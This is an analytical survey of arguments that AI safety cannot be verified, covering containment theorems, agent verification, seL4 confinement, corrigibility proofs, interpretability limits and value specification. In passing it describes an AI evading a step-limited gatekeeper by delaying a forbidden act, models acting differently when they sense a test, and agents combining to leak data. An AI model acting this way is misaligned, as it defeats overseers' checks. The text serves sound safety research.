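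In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. Rice's theorem says that any property of what programs do is undecidable, meaning that no program can check it for all programs, unless every program has the property or none does. "Never outputs the letter X" is such a property, and so is "never harms anyone", if harm can be defined precisely enough. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines, which is easy to check.

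Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a program that must never open a safe. If it is going to break the rule, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching proves that it never will. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe only if it finds one. Certifying this program would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, which says that there is no such number. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every customer, watching can't establish a violation either, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

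### From programs to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They defined containment as blocking the AI's program when running it would harm people and allowing it otherwise. Their proof used a program that carries out an arbitrary calculation and harms people if the calculation ever ends. A procedure that could always predict the harm could also always tell whether the calculation ends, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that. To extend the proof to superintelligence, they assumed that a superintelligent system must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

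The theorem's definition of containment excludes a box that stays locked, which would keep people safe but also block harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out only perfect sorting of harmful from harmless actions, which is much less than the title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero. They also point out that people use smartphones every day without a proof that no app will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from computability theory.

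The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge answered within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. The response adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

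This last suggestion looks weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) attributes the problem to this ability. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, but a model connected to a computer can start a calculation of any length. The paper describes an agent that has a computer run one program and, if that program halts, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program halts. A time limit on each request would not remove the difficulty, because an agent could spread an endless calculation over many short requests. The question becomes decidable if the agent's memory and total running time are both limited, though checking can still take a great deal of computation.

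Other papers extend the argument to alignment, which means making an AI pursue what people intend. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent will stay under human control after an attacker has modified it. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, conclude that perfect alignment is unattainable and suggest using a mixture of AI agents with different aims that keep one another in check. They had language models debate ten ethical topics and analysed 1,029 comments. Models with openly available weights changed their opinions under provocation more often than proprietary models. This finding is not evidence for undecidability, and the debates didn't test whether the mixture would prevent harm.

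### Engineers choose what to build

All of these theorems are worst-case claims about whole classes of programs. An engineer needs a guarantee for only one program, and can choose one whose safety is easy to prove. For example, a program that prints a fixed message and stops is provably safe, but it has little practical use.

The choice is less free with neural networks. Engineers choose the network's structure and training data, but training sets the weights, so nobody decides what each of a trillion weights should do. Proving anything about the result may be extremely hard, but that has little to do with Turing's halting problem, because a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts.

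### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

Contrary defeats the checker only because the checker has to answer yes or no. If the checker may also answer "unknown", and the gatekeeper allows only programs judged "harmless", Contrary doesn't run. Linux has used this approach for years in its eBPF verifier, which examines small add-on programs before they run inside the core of the operating system and rejects any that it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle lists several such arrangements, each with a trade-off.

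| Method | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | Admits only programs it can prove safe | Some safe programs |
| Proof-carrying code | Each program arrives with a proof for the gatekeeper to check | Safe programs whose authors can't supply a proof |
| Computation budget, as on the Ethereum network | Stops every program after a set amount of work | Long calculations |
| Runtime monitor | Blocks the forbidden act when the program attempts it | Knowing the outcome in advance |

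Pérez-Acle proves that every reliable rulebook fails to certify infinitely many safe programs. One of them, only slightly longer than the rulebook, opens the safe if the rulebook certifies it and otherwise does nothing. A reliable rulebook can't certify this program, so the program does nothing and is safe. Excluding it loses nothing useful. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, basic methods reached a verdict on the safe-opening rule for 98.2% and were never wrong.

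In another sample of 2.2 million random programs with up to 24 instructions, 1.6% opened the safe. Watching each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the longest programs that opened it, but watching for 128 steps missed none. The obstacle is therefore rare in random programs. This is only moderately reassuring, because an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper would not write random programs. It could easily write one that waits 129 steps before opening the safe. A gatekeeper that refuses whatever it can't prove safe would still be protected, but it might have to refuse a lot of useful work.

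### Finite machines

Every real computer is finite, so in theory the question is decidable. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it gets no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps and then repeat itself forever, so if it has broken no rule by then, it never will. But waiting that long is impractical even for a tiny memory, because 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allow about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

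A checker that is always correct must spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them. Pérez-Acle shows this by giving Contrary a limit of T steps and having it run the checker on its own code. If the checker answers with time to spare, Contrary does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Checking for that long is practical if the limit is an hour and the gatekeeper has a sealed computer for the test. Nayebi similarly finds that a randomised method can efficiently certify an agent's safety over a fixed number of steps.

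Checking an agent gets harder when the guarantee has to cover many possible inputs. Franco and Gershenson show that even with limits on memory and running time, the task is PSPACE-complete, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers think such problems need exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved it, so the result is conditional. It also applies only to the worst case, as does the hardness of 3-SAT, and engineers routinely solve large 3-SAT problems.

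### What the seL4 proof covers

Engineers have proved useful software correct. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core part that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code follow a formal specification exactly. The code therefore never crashes or writes outside its own memory. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, and it exposed 144 defects that testing had missed.

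In 2009 the team also assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of low-level assembly code worked correctly. They later checked the compiled program too, and proved that the kernel stops programs from altering or reading data they have no right to. Those proofs don't cover timing leaks, where a program learns a secret from how long something takes. The specification describes only the kernel, so seL4 can meet it while running a fraudulent banking program.

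seL4 confines programs without predicting what they will do, which is encouraging for AI. In a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, hired hackers began with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not break out into the rest. A verified kernel could confine an AI's code in the same way. But it could not check whether the messages that the AI is allowed to send are harmful, and a persuasive message may do more harm than a stray memory access. No one has written a specification for "does not manipulate people" that a proof could use. The AI systems that now produce machine-checked mathematics should make proofs like seL4's take much less work, but they don't supply the missing specification.

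### Building from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI for alignment. They propose building AIs from a small set of components proved to be aligned and to halt, and combining these only in ways that preserve both properties. An engineer could build endlessly many systems this way, each guaranteed to be aligned and to halt.

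Their main example is a filter. They assume there is a program, the judge, that can determine from an AI's input and output whether the output is acceptable. Checking a network on every input is infeasible, since there are 2^8000 possible texts of 1,000 eight-bit characters. So the judge checks each output as it appears, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless stock reply. The final output always passes the judge's check, provided that the network and the judge both halt.

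The guarantee is real, but it depends mostly on the judge, which Melo and colleagues take as given. Writing a judge would mean specifying what people value, and there are separate impossibility results about inferring preferences from behaviour. They also acknowledge that an agent running in a loop can escape the guarantee, because the loop may never end and the judge approves only single outputs. They propose forcing the agent to stop with a counter or a growing penalty for continuing. They note that this makes the system's alignment decidable but does not by itself make the system aligned. They ran no experiments.

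Franco and Gershenson find that agents proved safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one agent may read customer records but not send anything, while another may send e-mail but not read the records. If the two exchange notes, the records can leak. The proposal still works in principle, because it allows only combinations that preserve safety, but somebody has to find useful ones.

Nayebi's design relies on a less ambitious specification. It gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority. Deferring to humans and preserving their access to the off switch both rank above the agent's task. Nayebi proves that this ordering keeps the agent correctable in a simplified game, and that small errors in learning the goals cause only a limited risk of failure. Nayebi recognises that keeping those errors small in unfamiliar situations is a well-known problem in machine learning.

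### From one theorem to "only narrow AI"

Some preprints draw far broader conclusions. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that only narrow AI, not AI with general abilities, can have a lasting certificate of safety. The argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under mild conditions no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. This result is a correct application of Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

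Gumbau Mezquita then mistakenly infers that a lasting certificate is possible only once a system has stopped changing what it computes, and so has stopped being general, on the grounds that a certificate for a changing system would amount to the algorithm that the theorem rules out. But a certificate has to handle only one program, not every program as that algorithm would.

To see the difference, suppose "safe" means that a program answers every input with an even number. The rewriting rule depends on the program's answer to the input 0. If that answer is 0, the next version adds 1 to all the old answers, and otherwise it adds 2. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it turns the safe program that always answers 0 into an unsafe one that always answers 1, and leaves a program that never answers (which counts as unsafe) unchanged. If the first program always answers 2, the next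 version always answers 4, the one after that always answers 6, and so on. The system never stops changing, but every future version can be certified as safe because adding 2 to a positive even number gives another positive even number.

Such a toy is obviously not general intelligence, so the claim about general intelligence needs its own argument, which the theorem doesn't supply. As with von Neumann's proof about hidden variables, the mathematics is correct, but readers could easily conclude more than it shows. Gumbau Mezquita partly concedes this by allowing that the theorem does not apply if designers restrict the permitted rewrites, which would limit self-improvement to some extent. The interesting question is how much self-improvement would be lost, and nobody seems to have measured it.

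The same preprint argues, against Melo and colleagues, that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite machines. That is true, but a designer needs a certificate only for the machine being built. The preprint also argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must be as general as the AI, and therefore as hard to certify. That may hold for a supervisor that has to understand everything the AI does, but the seL4 kernel enforces a narrower rule on programs far more complicated than itself.

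Jasper Yao's preprints make even stronger claims. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that checking an AI's safety is intractable, but explicitly assumes that safety requires a guarantee for every possible input. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) starts from the fact that large neural networks can imitate almost any function, including functions full of "catastrophes". In mathematics, these are points where a tiny change of input causes a sudden change of output, which in an image classifier might mean labelling a cat as a dog. The paper treats these points as catastrophic failures in the ordinary sense, and also draws conclusions about what any useful network must do from what networks can imitate. One corollary, that any AI capable of solving alignment must itself be unaligned, follows only if both steps are sound.

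### Who has to prove what

Even if none of these proofs rules out safe AI, nobody has proved that safe AI is possible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy argues that researchers assume the control problem has a solution, although nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it does. He also argues that complete control is impossible, because an AI ordered to disobey can neither obey nor disobey that order without contradiction. This shows that nothing can follow every conceivable order, which is equally true of a human assistant and has never been much of a problem.

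Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued in a 2023 LessWrong essay, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, against assuming that the problem can be solved. Ellen thinks the field set out to solve it without first checking whether a solution was possible, much as inventors once tried to build perpetual motion machines. He wants researchers to look for proofs of impossibility as well as solutions. He is pessimistic because he thinks AI machinery able to maintain itself would affect its surroundings in more ways than any built-in control system could track and correct. The argument is informal, and whether it holds depends largely on how many of those effects a controller would need to track.

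Eliezer Yudkowsky had already replied to claims of this kind in his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. People often told him that friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint in its own code. He answered that one should study a challenge in the best available technical detail before declaring it impossible, especially when so much depends on the answer. A claim that something is impossible covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and he gave flying machines and nuclear energy as examples of such claims that turned out to be wrong. Yampolskiy agrees that the problem deserves such study. Yudkowsky has since called for a halt to building superintelligence. He thinks a solution exists but expects people to fail in the time available.

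Treating research and deployment as separate decisions resolves much of this dispute. Funding research doesn't require proof that it will succeed, and nobody had such proof for flight. But the builder of a system that might kill a great many people should have to show that it is safe before releasing it, just as a drug company can't sell a medicine just because nobody has proved it harmful. Yampolskiy's point is a strong argument about deployment but weak evidence that control is impossible, since we would expect a young field to lack a proof of solvability whether or not control is possible.

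Ellen is right that the effort is lopsided. Brcic and the researchers discussed above who argue for limits number 18. Most of them have other work, so their combined effort is probably less than that of ten full-time people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts roughly 600 people in technical research. Most of them are on the other side, though few work on mathematical guarantees. Nobody seems to have counted those who do, and 50 to 200 is a reasonable guess. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA announced £59 million for a programme on such guarantees. Because so few people are looking for a proof that control is impossible, the lack of a convincing one is only weak evidence that control is possible. Funding a few more researchers to work on Ellen's question would cost little and might save the others a lot of time.

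### Audit record

- Exact claim: no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will cause harm. The stronger claim is that nobody can certify any sufficiently general AI as safe.
- Support: for the first claim, the theorems of Turing and Rice. For the stronger claim, arguments that treat a limit on checking all programs as a limit on checking one, or that demand perfect sorting. Results on finite agents are worst-case, and their practical force depends on unproved conjectures.
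- Dedicated effort: none is relevant to the theorems. Engineers have worked for decades on proving ordinary software correct, including about 20 person-years on seL4. Perhaps 50 to 200 people work on guarantees for AI, and fewer than ten full-time on proving control impossible.
- Present status: the first claim stands permanently. The stronger claim is unproved. Engineers can certify small programs and confine large ones, but nobody has certified a leading AI model as safe, partly because nobody has written down what the certificate should say.

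## Can large neural networks be understood?

A safety certificate for a neural network would be easier to write if people could tell what its trained weights do. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its practitioners look for circuits, small groups of connected neurons that together do one job, such as adding two digits. (A neuron here is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result.)

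People who say that nobody can understand a large model may mean that nobody can explain everything it does, or that nobody can understand it well enough for a particular safety task. A safety task usually requires less than a complete explanation. For example, it might require finding out whether a medical model relies on the hospital's watermark on an X-ray instead of the lungs. Four arguments support the claim, and most are much stronger against complete understanding than against the understanding a safety task requires.

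### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone could compress a leading model into an explanation that a person can keep in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If that much compression were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved that problem ages ago.

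A rough count supports doubts that a short explanation could completely describe a large network. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2^8000 explanations of that length. A terabyte of weights can take 2^(8 trillion) different settings, so almost none of those settings can have its own complete description in a kilobyte. Trained models are not random settings, and engineers do shrink them several-fold with little loss, but a kilobyte description would require shrinking a terabyte model a billion-fold.

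A person doesn't have to hold a whole explanation in mind at once, though. A jumbo jet has about six million parts, and nobody knows them all, but engineers understand it because they can study the fuel system without thinking about the seats. The dispute is over whether a neural network also has parts that can be studied separately. The jet's designers kept its systems separate on purpose, whereas nothing in training obviously forces a network to develop separate parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns instead of single molecules or cells.

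The argument makes it very unlikely that one person could completely understand a large network. It is a weaker objection to a particular safety task, since the answer to the X-ray question is a single word. It still applies somewhat, because a short summary leaves out rare cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the danger is often in those. They still recommend studying a model's internals, but from the top down, using representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop that method, so he has a stake in the comparison.

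### Several explanations for one network

Non-identifiability means that several different explanations fit all possible data equally well. For example, a tiny network that should output 1 when exactly one of A and B is on could compute "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Both recipes give the same output for all four combinations of A and B, so the outputs can't show which one the network uses.

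The two recipes have different intermediate steps, so looking inside this network ought to help tell them apart, but someone has to decide what the numbers in its neurons mean. Its output is the first hidden neuron's value minus twice the second's.

| A | B | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
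| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who treats every value above zero as "yes" will read the first neuron as "at least one input is on" and the second as "both inputs are on", which gives the first recipe. Someone else may read the first neuron as a count of the inputs that are on, and the second as a correction when the count reaches two. This second reading uses arithmetic instead of logic and describes the network just as accurately.

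In a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, researchers listed every candidate explanation of networks nearly this small, instead of stopping at the first one that passed the usual tests. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

A network may have no single correct explanation, at least by the tests the field normally uses, though stricter tests might leave only one. Many safety tasks don't need a unique explanation. Two explanations of a network are interchangeable if they make the same predictions about what happens when somebody changes the input or switches off a neuron. Bohm's theory and ordinary quantum mechanics are interchangeable in the same way, because they predict the same experimental results.

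A problem arises when explanations of a model's behavior make the same predictions for every case anyone has tried but different predictions for other cases. For example, "the model refuses to help with weapons" and "the model refuses whenever a request looks like a test" could both fit a year of testing.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also make up a large part of today's language models. One task it examines is finding, for a given network and input, a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output by itself.

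The proof that finding small circuits is hard works by turning a question about who knows whom into a question about circuits. To check whether a crowd contains four people who all know each other, one could build a network with an input neuron, an output neuron, one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron fires only if the neurons of both people fire, and the output neuron fires only if at least six pair neurons fire. Four people form six pairs, and fewer people form fewer. A working circuit of 12 neurons (one input, four people, six pairs, one output) therefore exists only if four people all know each other. Finding groups of four is easy, but the problem gets hard as the group gets larger, and a fast method for finding small circuits would solve it at any size.

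The network in this proof has only four layers, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth. The table lists some of the results and the unproved conjecture each one depends on.

| Task | Result | Conjecture needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that reproduces the output for one input | No polynomial-time method | P ≠ NP |
| Find a small circuit that reproduces the output for every input | No polynomial-time method | P ≠ NP |
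| Find a few neurons whose removal changes an output | No polynomial-time method | P ≠ NP |
| Do any of these in a shallow network, for a small set of neurons | Still no efficient method | The fixed-parameter conjecture |
| Find a working circuit, of any size, and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | None |
| Find the neurons that respond to a given concept | Polynomial time | None |

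Whether P ≠ NP is still an open question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, even though an AI system proved a related algebraic statement in November.

The fixed-parameter conjecture is a stronger assumption. It implies that some problems stay hard even when one of their quantities, such as the size of the group of friends, is small. According to *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, the conjecture used to draw support from the fact that refuting it would also have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It has now lost that support, but it remains open.

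The fifth task in the table shows how much easier a task can become when its goal is slightly weaker. One starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit from just before the change still produces the original output, and it needs the last neuron removed to do so. With a million neurons, this takes at most a million runs, or about twenty if each run halves the range where the change could be. However, the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

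Adolfi and colleagues think that popular methods of circuit discovery succeed, when they do, because they are solving this easier task. That would also explain why the circuits these methods find are often larger than necessary and sometimes fail on new inputs.

All the hardness results are worst-case claims. They rule out a method that finds the smallest circuit in every network within a reasonable time, but a method could still succeed on a particular network of interest. Researchers can also translate the task for a single input into 3-SAT and use solvers that work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues are not optimistic that real networks will be easier than the worst case, because experiments so far suggest they are not, but they say that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret models.

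The second row is the most worrying for safety. Knowing the smallest possible circuit is rarely important, but it matters a great deal whether an explanation holds for every input, and establishing that is probably harder than establishing it for a single input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this problem with automated methods that find circuits and prove guarantees about them. Proofs about neural networks have mostly been practical for networks far smaller than a leading language model.

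### What attribution scores leave out

Feature attribution methods score how much each input feature contributed to the result, rather than looking for circuits. For example, they might score how much an applicant's income contributed to a loan decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a popular family of these methods, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to do better than guessing.

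Methods in this family have two properties. They are complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output in this case and its average output over some baseline:

sum of scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

They are also linear. If the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

For example, suppose a lender's model considers only income. It gives an applicant with £50,000 a rating of 0.6 and the baseline, an income of zero, a rating of 0.1. Completeness requires the score for income to be the difference, 0.5. Because the score depends only on those two ratings, it is the same whether the rating is still rising at £50,000 or peaked at £40,000 and is now falling. Most people would take a score of 0.5 to mean that a higher income would help the applicant, but in the second case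 a slightly higher income would lower the rating.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, under three conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the case in question, the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood, and the class of models must be rich enough to contain functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks are. Then any test that relies only on the score satisfies

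sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of reporting nothing when it is absent, each taken for the model where that chance is lowest. Deciding by coin toss gives 0.5 for each, a sum of 1.

Since this is another worst-case result, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well different methods could be used to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost every time. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output at the given input, sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

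Of the four arguments, this one bears most directly on safety tasks, because it rules out relying on these scores alone to check for the watermark on the X-ray. One can still check by changing the watermark, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method works for testing a specific suspicion but not for a general search. They conclude that the goals of interpretability are "not impossible to achieve" but may need new methods.

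### Sparse autoencoders

Research since 2023 gives some idea of how far people can get in practice. One early obstacle was that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, by representing each concept as a pattern across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It learns a long list of fixed patterns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, called features, and rewrites the activity of the first network as

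activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

with nearly all of the strengths f equal to zero at any moment. Researchers then look at what kind of text makes each feature active and give it a label.

Anthropic first tried extracting features in 2023, on an artificially simple model with 512 neurons, and found thousands. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions one that represented God, and recalls the optimism of the time. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 that year. But when OpenAI replaced the model's activity with a version rebuilt from those features, GPT-4 did only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore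 left out a good deal of the information the model used.

Google DeepMind then tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They did worse than a simple baseline, and in March 2025 the company announced that it was giving them lower priority. The result is good evidence against using them where researchers already have labelled examples of what they are looking for, because a simple classifier can learn from the labels directly. It is weaker evidence against using them to find concepts nobody has thought to label.

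Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far from trying to understand neural networks "roughly nonexistent" and list several disappointments. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a model, barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT had a clear meaning on one set of sentences and a different one on another. In 2023 DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in its 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

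### Circuit tracing

That verdict leaves out circuit tracing, which Anthropic had published two months earlier. Its researchers approximated the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku with interpretable features, and graphed how those features influenced one another on a single prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step toward "Austin". They then swapped in the features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a plausible label for a feature, because the swap could easily have failed. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for the rhyme word became active before it wrote the line ending in that word.

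The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only part of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers developed the method, chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the share might be lower for an outsider using random prompts.

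At two hours per prompt, a thousand full-time analysts would get through about a million a year, a tiny share of what a billion users type. More capable AI models could do much of this work, but that wouldn't by itself raise the share of prompts the method can explain.

Researchers can also change the model instead of the method used to study it. In November 2025 OpenAI described small language models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. Such models are expensive to train for what they can do, and nobody has shown that a leading model could be built this way.

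### Amodei's target for 2027

In an April 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. He allowed five to ten years for a fuller "MRI for AI."

As of December 2026, the deadline is either a few weeks or just over a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means by the start or the end of that year. No published result seems to come close to the goal. It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had reached it, because there is no agreed list of model problems against which to measure "most". Counting only the problems found would not be enough either, since a detector that flags every model would find all of them. To test a detector, someone would have to plant known faults in a group of models, mix in some healthy ones, and count the misses and false alarms.

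Basic understanding of neural networks is also limited. In a post on P versus NP on 3 December 2026, Fortnow remarked in passing that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

Some useful work has come from seeking less than a full explanation of a network. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic described a direction in the activity of several openly available models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. Stopping the activity from drifting too far along that direction roughly halved harmful answers to certain manipulative prompts. The researchers didn't need to explain any circuit to do this, so their method is closer to the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour.

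### From full explanation to practical aims

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced a similar change of direction. They had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Instead they would start from a specific safety problem, such as probing a model for lying or auditing it for hidden objectives, then try the simplest method first and measure whether it helped.

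Leo Gao of OpenAI disagreed with them that month, arguing that researchers should keep aiming for full understanding. The disagreement is partly about future models. A simple detector may be the best tool for today's models but fail without warning on a different kind of model. A real explanation of how the model works would be more likely to show that something had changed. But a full explanation would not prevent harm if it came too late.

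Interpretability researchers tend to be more hopeful than the field's critics. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that success stories are increasing fast, though interpretability researchers are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He wrote this for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, so his audience was already mostly sympathetic.

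### How much work a decade amounts to

There seems to be no published count of interpretability researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors from about 20 companies, universities and non-profits, which shows how widely the work is spread but not how many people do it. If the number of full-time researchers grew by a constant percentage each year, from 10 in 2016 to 200 in 2026, the total would be around 600 person-years, about half of them since the start of 2024. Both headcounts are guesses, and the one for 2026 could be wrong by a factor of two. The seL4 proof alone took 20 person-years, for a small program that people had written to be readable, so 600 is not a lot for huge networks that nobody designed.

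Astral Codex Ten mentions spending of tens of millions of dollars, which looks low for the whole period. At $400,000 each, including computing, 600 person-years would cost $240 million, and Goodfire alone raised $50 million in April 2025.

Hendrycks and Hiscott put the record of failure at more than a decade, but much of the earlier work was on image classifiers, and large language models have existed for only about half that time. If complete understanding of a large model is possible, the chance that 600 person-years would have achieved it by now was perhaps 10%. The failure then raises the probability that it is impossible from 50% to only 53%, by the Bayes formula in the first section. The attempts also weren't independent, because a large part of the field spent 2023 and 2024 on sparse autoencoders.

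The same formula gives a different answer for the narrower claim that sparse autoencoders are not a good way to detect harmful messages. If they were a good way, DeepMind's test would have had perhaps an 80% chance of showing this. The test did not show this, which should raise the probability of the narrower claim from 50% to 83%.

Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly recommend spending less on mechanistic work and planning on the assumption that it will not succeed. This recommendation doesn't depend on success being impossible. A company releasing a model next spring needs a safety plan by then, and a method that might need another 5,000 person-years of work is of little use to it.

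Research done by AI systems could change the timetable, and it has already overturned expectations in mathematics. An automatic check made that possible, and interpretability has a partial version of it. An AI system can propose an explanation, predict what will happen when a feature is switched off, and run the experiment, thousands of times a day without a human judge. But the experiments only test the cases somebody thought to run, so they can't by themselves rule out an explanation that fails on the rare input that matters.

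### Audit record

- Exact claim: nobody can understand a large neural network. In the strong form this means a complete explanation that a person can follow. In the weaker form it means any understanding good enough for a given safety task.
- Support: for the strong form, an informal argument from compression, exhaustive searches showing that tiny networks have several valid explanations, and worst-case hardness results that depend on P ≠ NP or the fixed-parameter conjecture. For the weaker form, a theorem against one family of attribution methods and a series of disappointing experiments.
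- Dedicated effort: perhaps 600 person-years and a few hundred million dollars since about 2016, both rough guesses. Approaches include feature visualisation, attribution, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing, sparse models and representation engineering, with a heavy concentration on sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024.
- Present status: the strong form is probably true for one unaided person, and open for teams working with AI. The weaker form is false for some narrow tasks, such as testing whether a model depends on a particular feature. Nobody can yet use interpretability to vouch for the safety of a leading model as a whole.

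## Can human values be specified for a machine?

Someone who understood every computation in a model would still have to specify what the model should do. Engineers have tried to give machines human values in three main ways: inferring them from what people do, combining many people's answers to questions, and writing a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a score to outcomes or actions. Impossibility theorems limit all three approaches. Since about 2022, companies have also given language models written principles, a method the theorems don't directly address.

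### One behaviour, several motives

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function that would explain someone's observed actions. These methods need an assumption about how people's desires lead to their actions. Most assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips, but many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that assumed the student planned well might infer that the student enjoys losing sleep.

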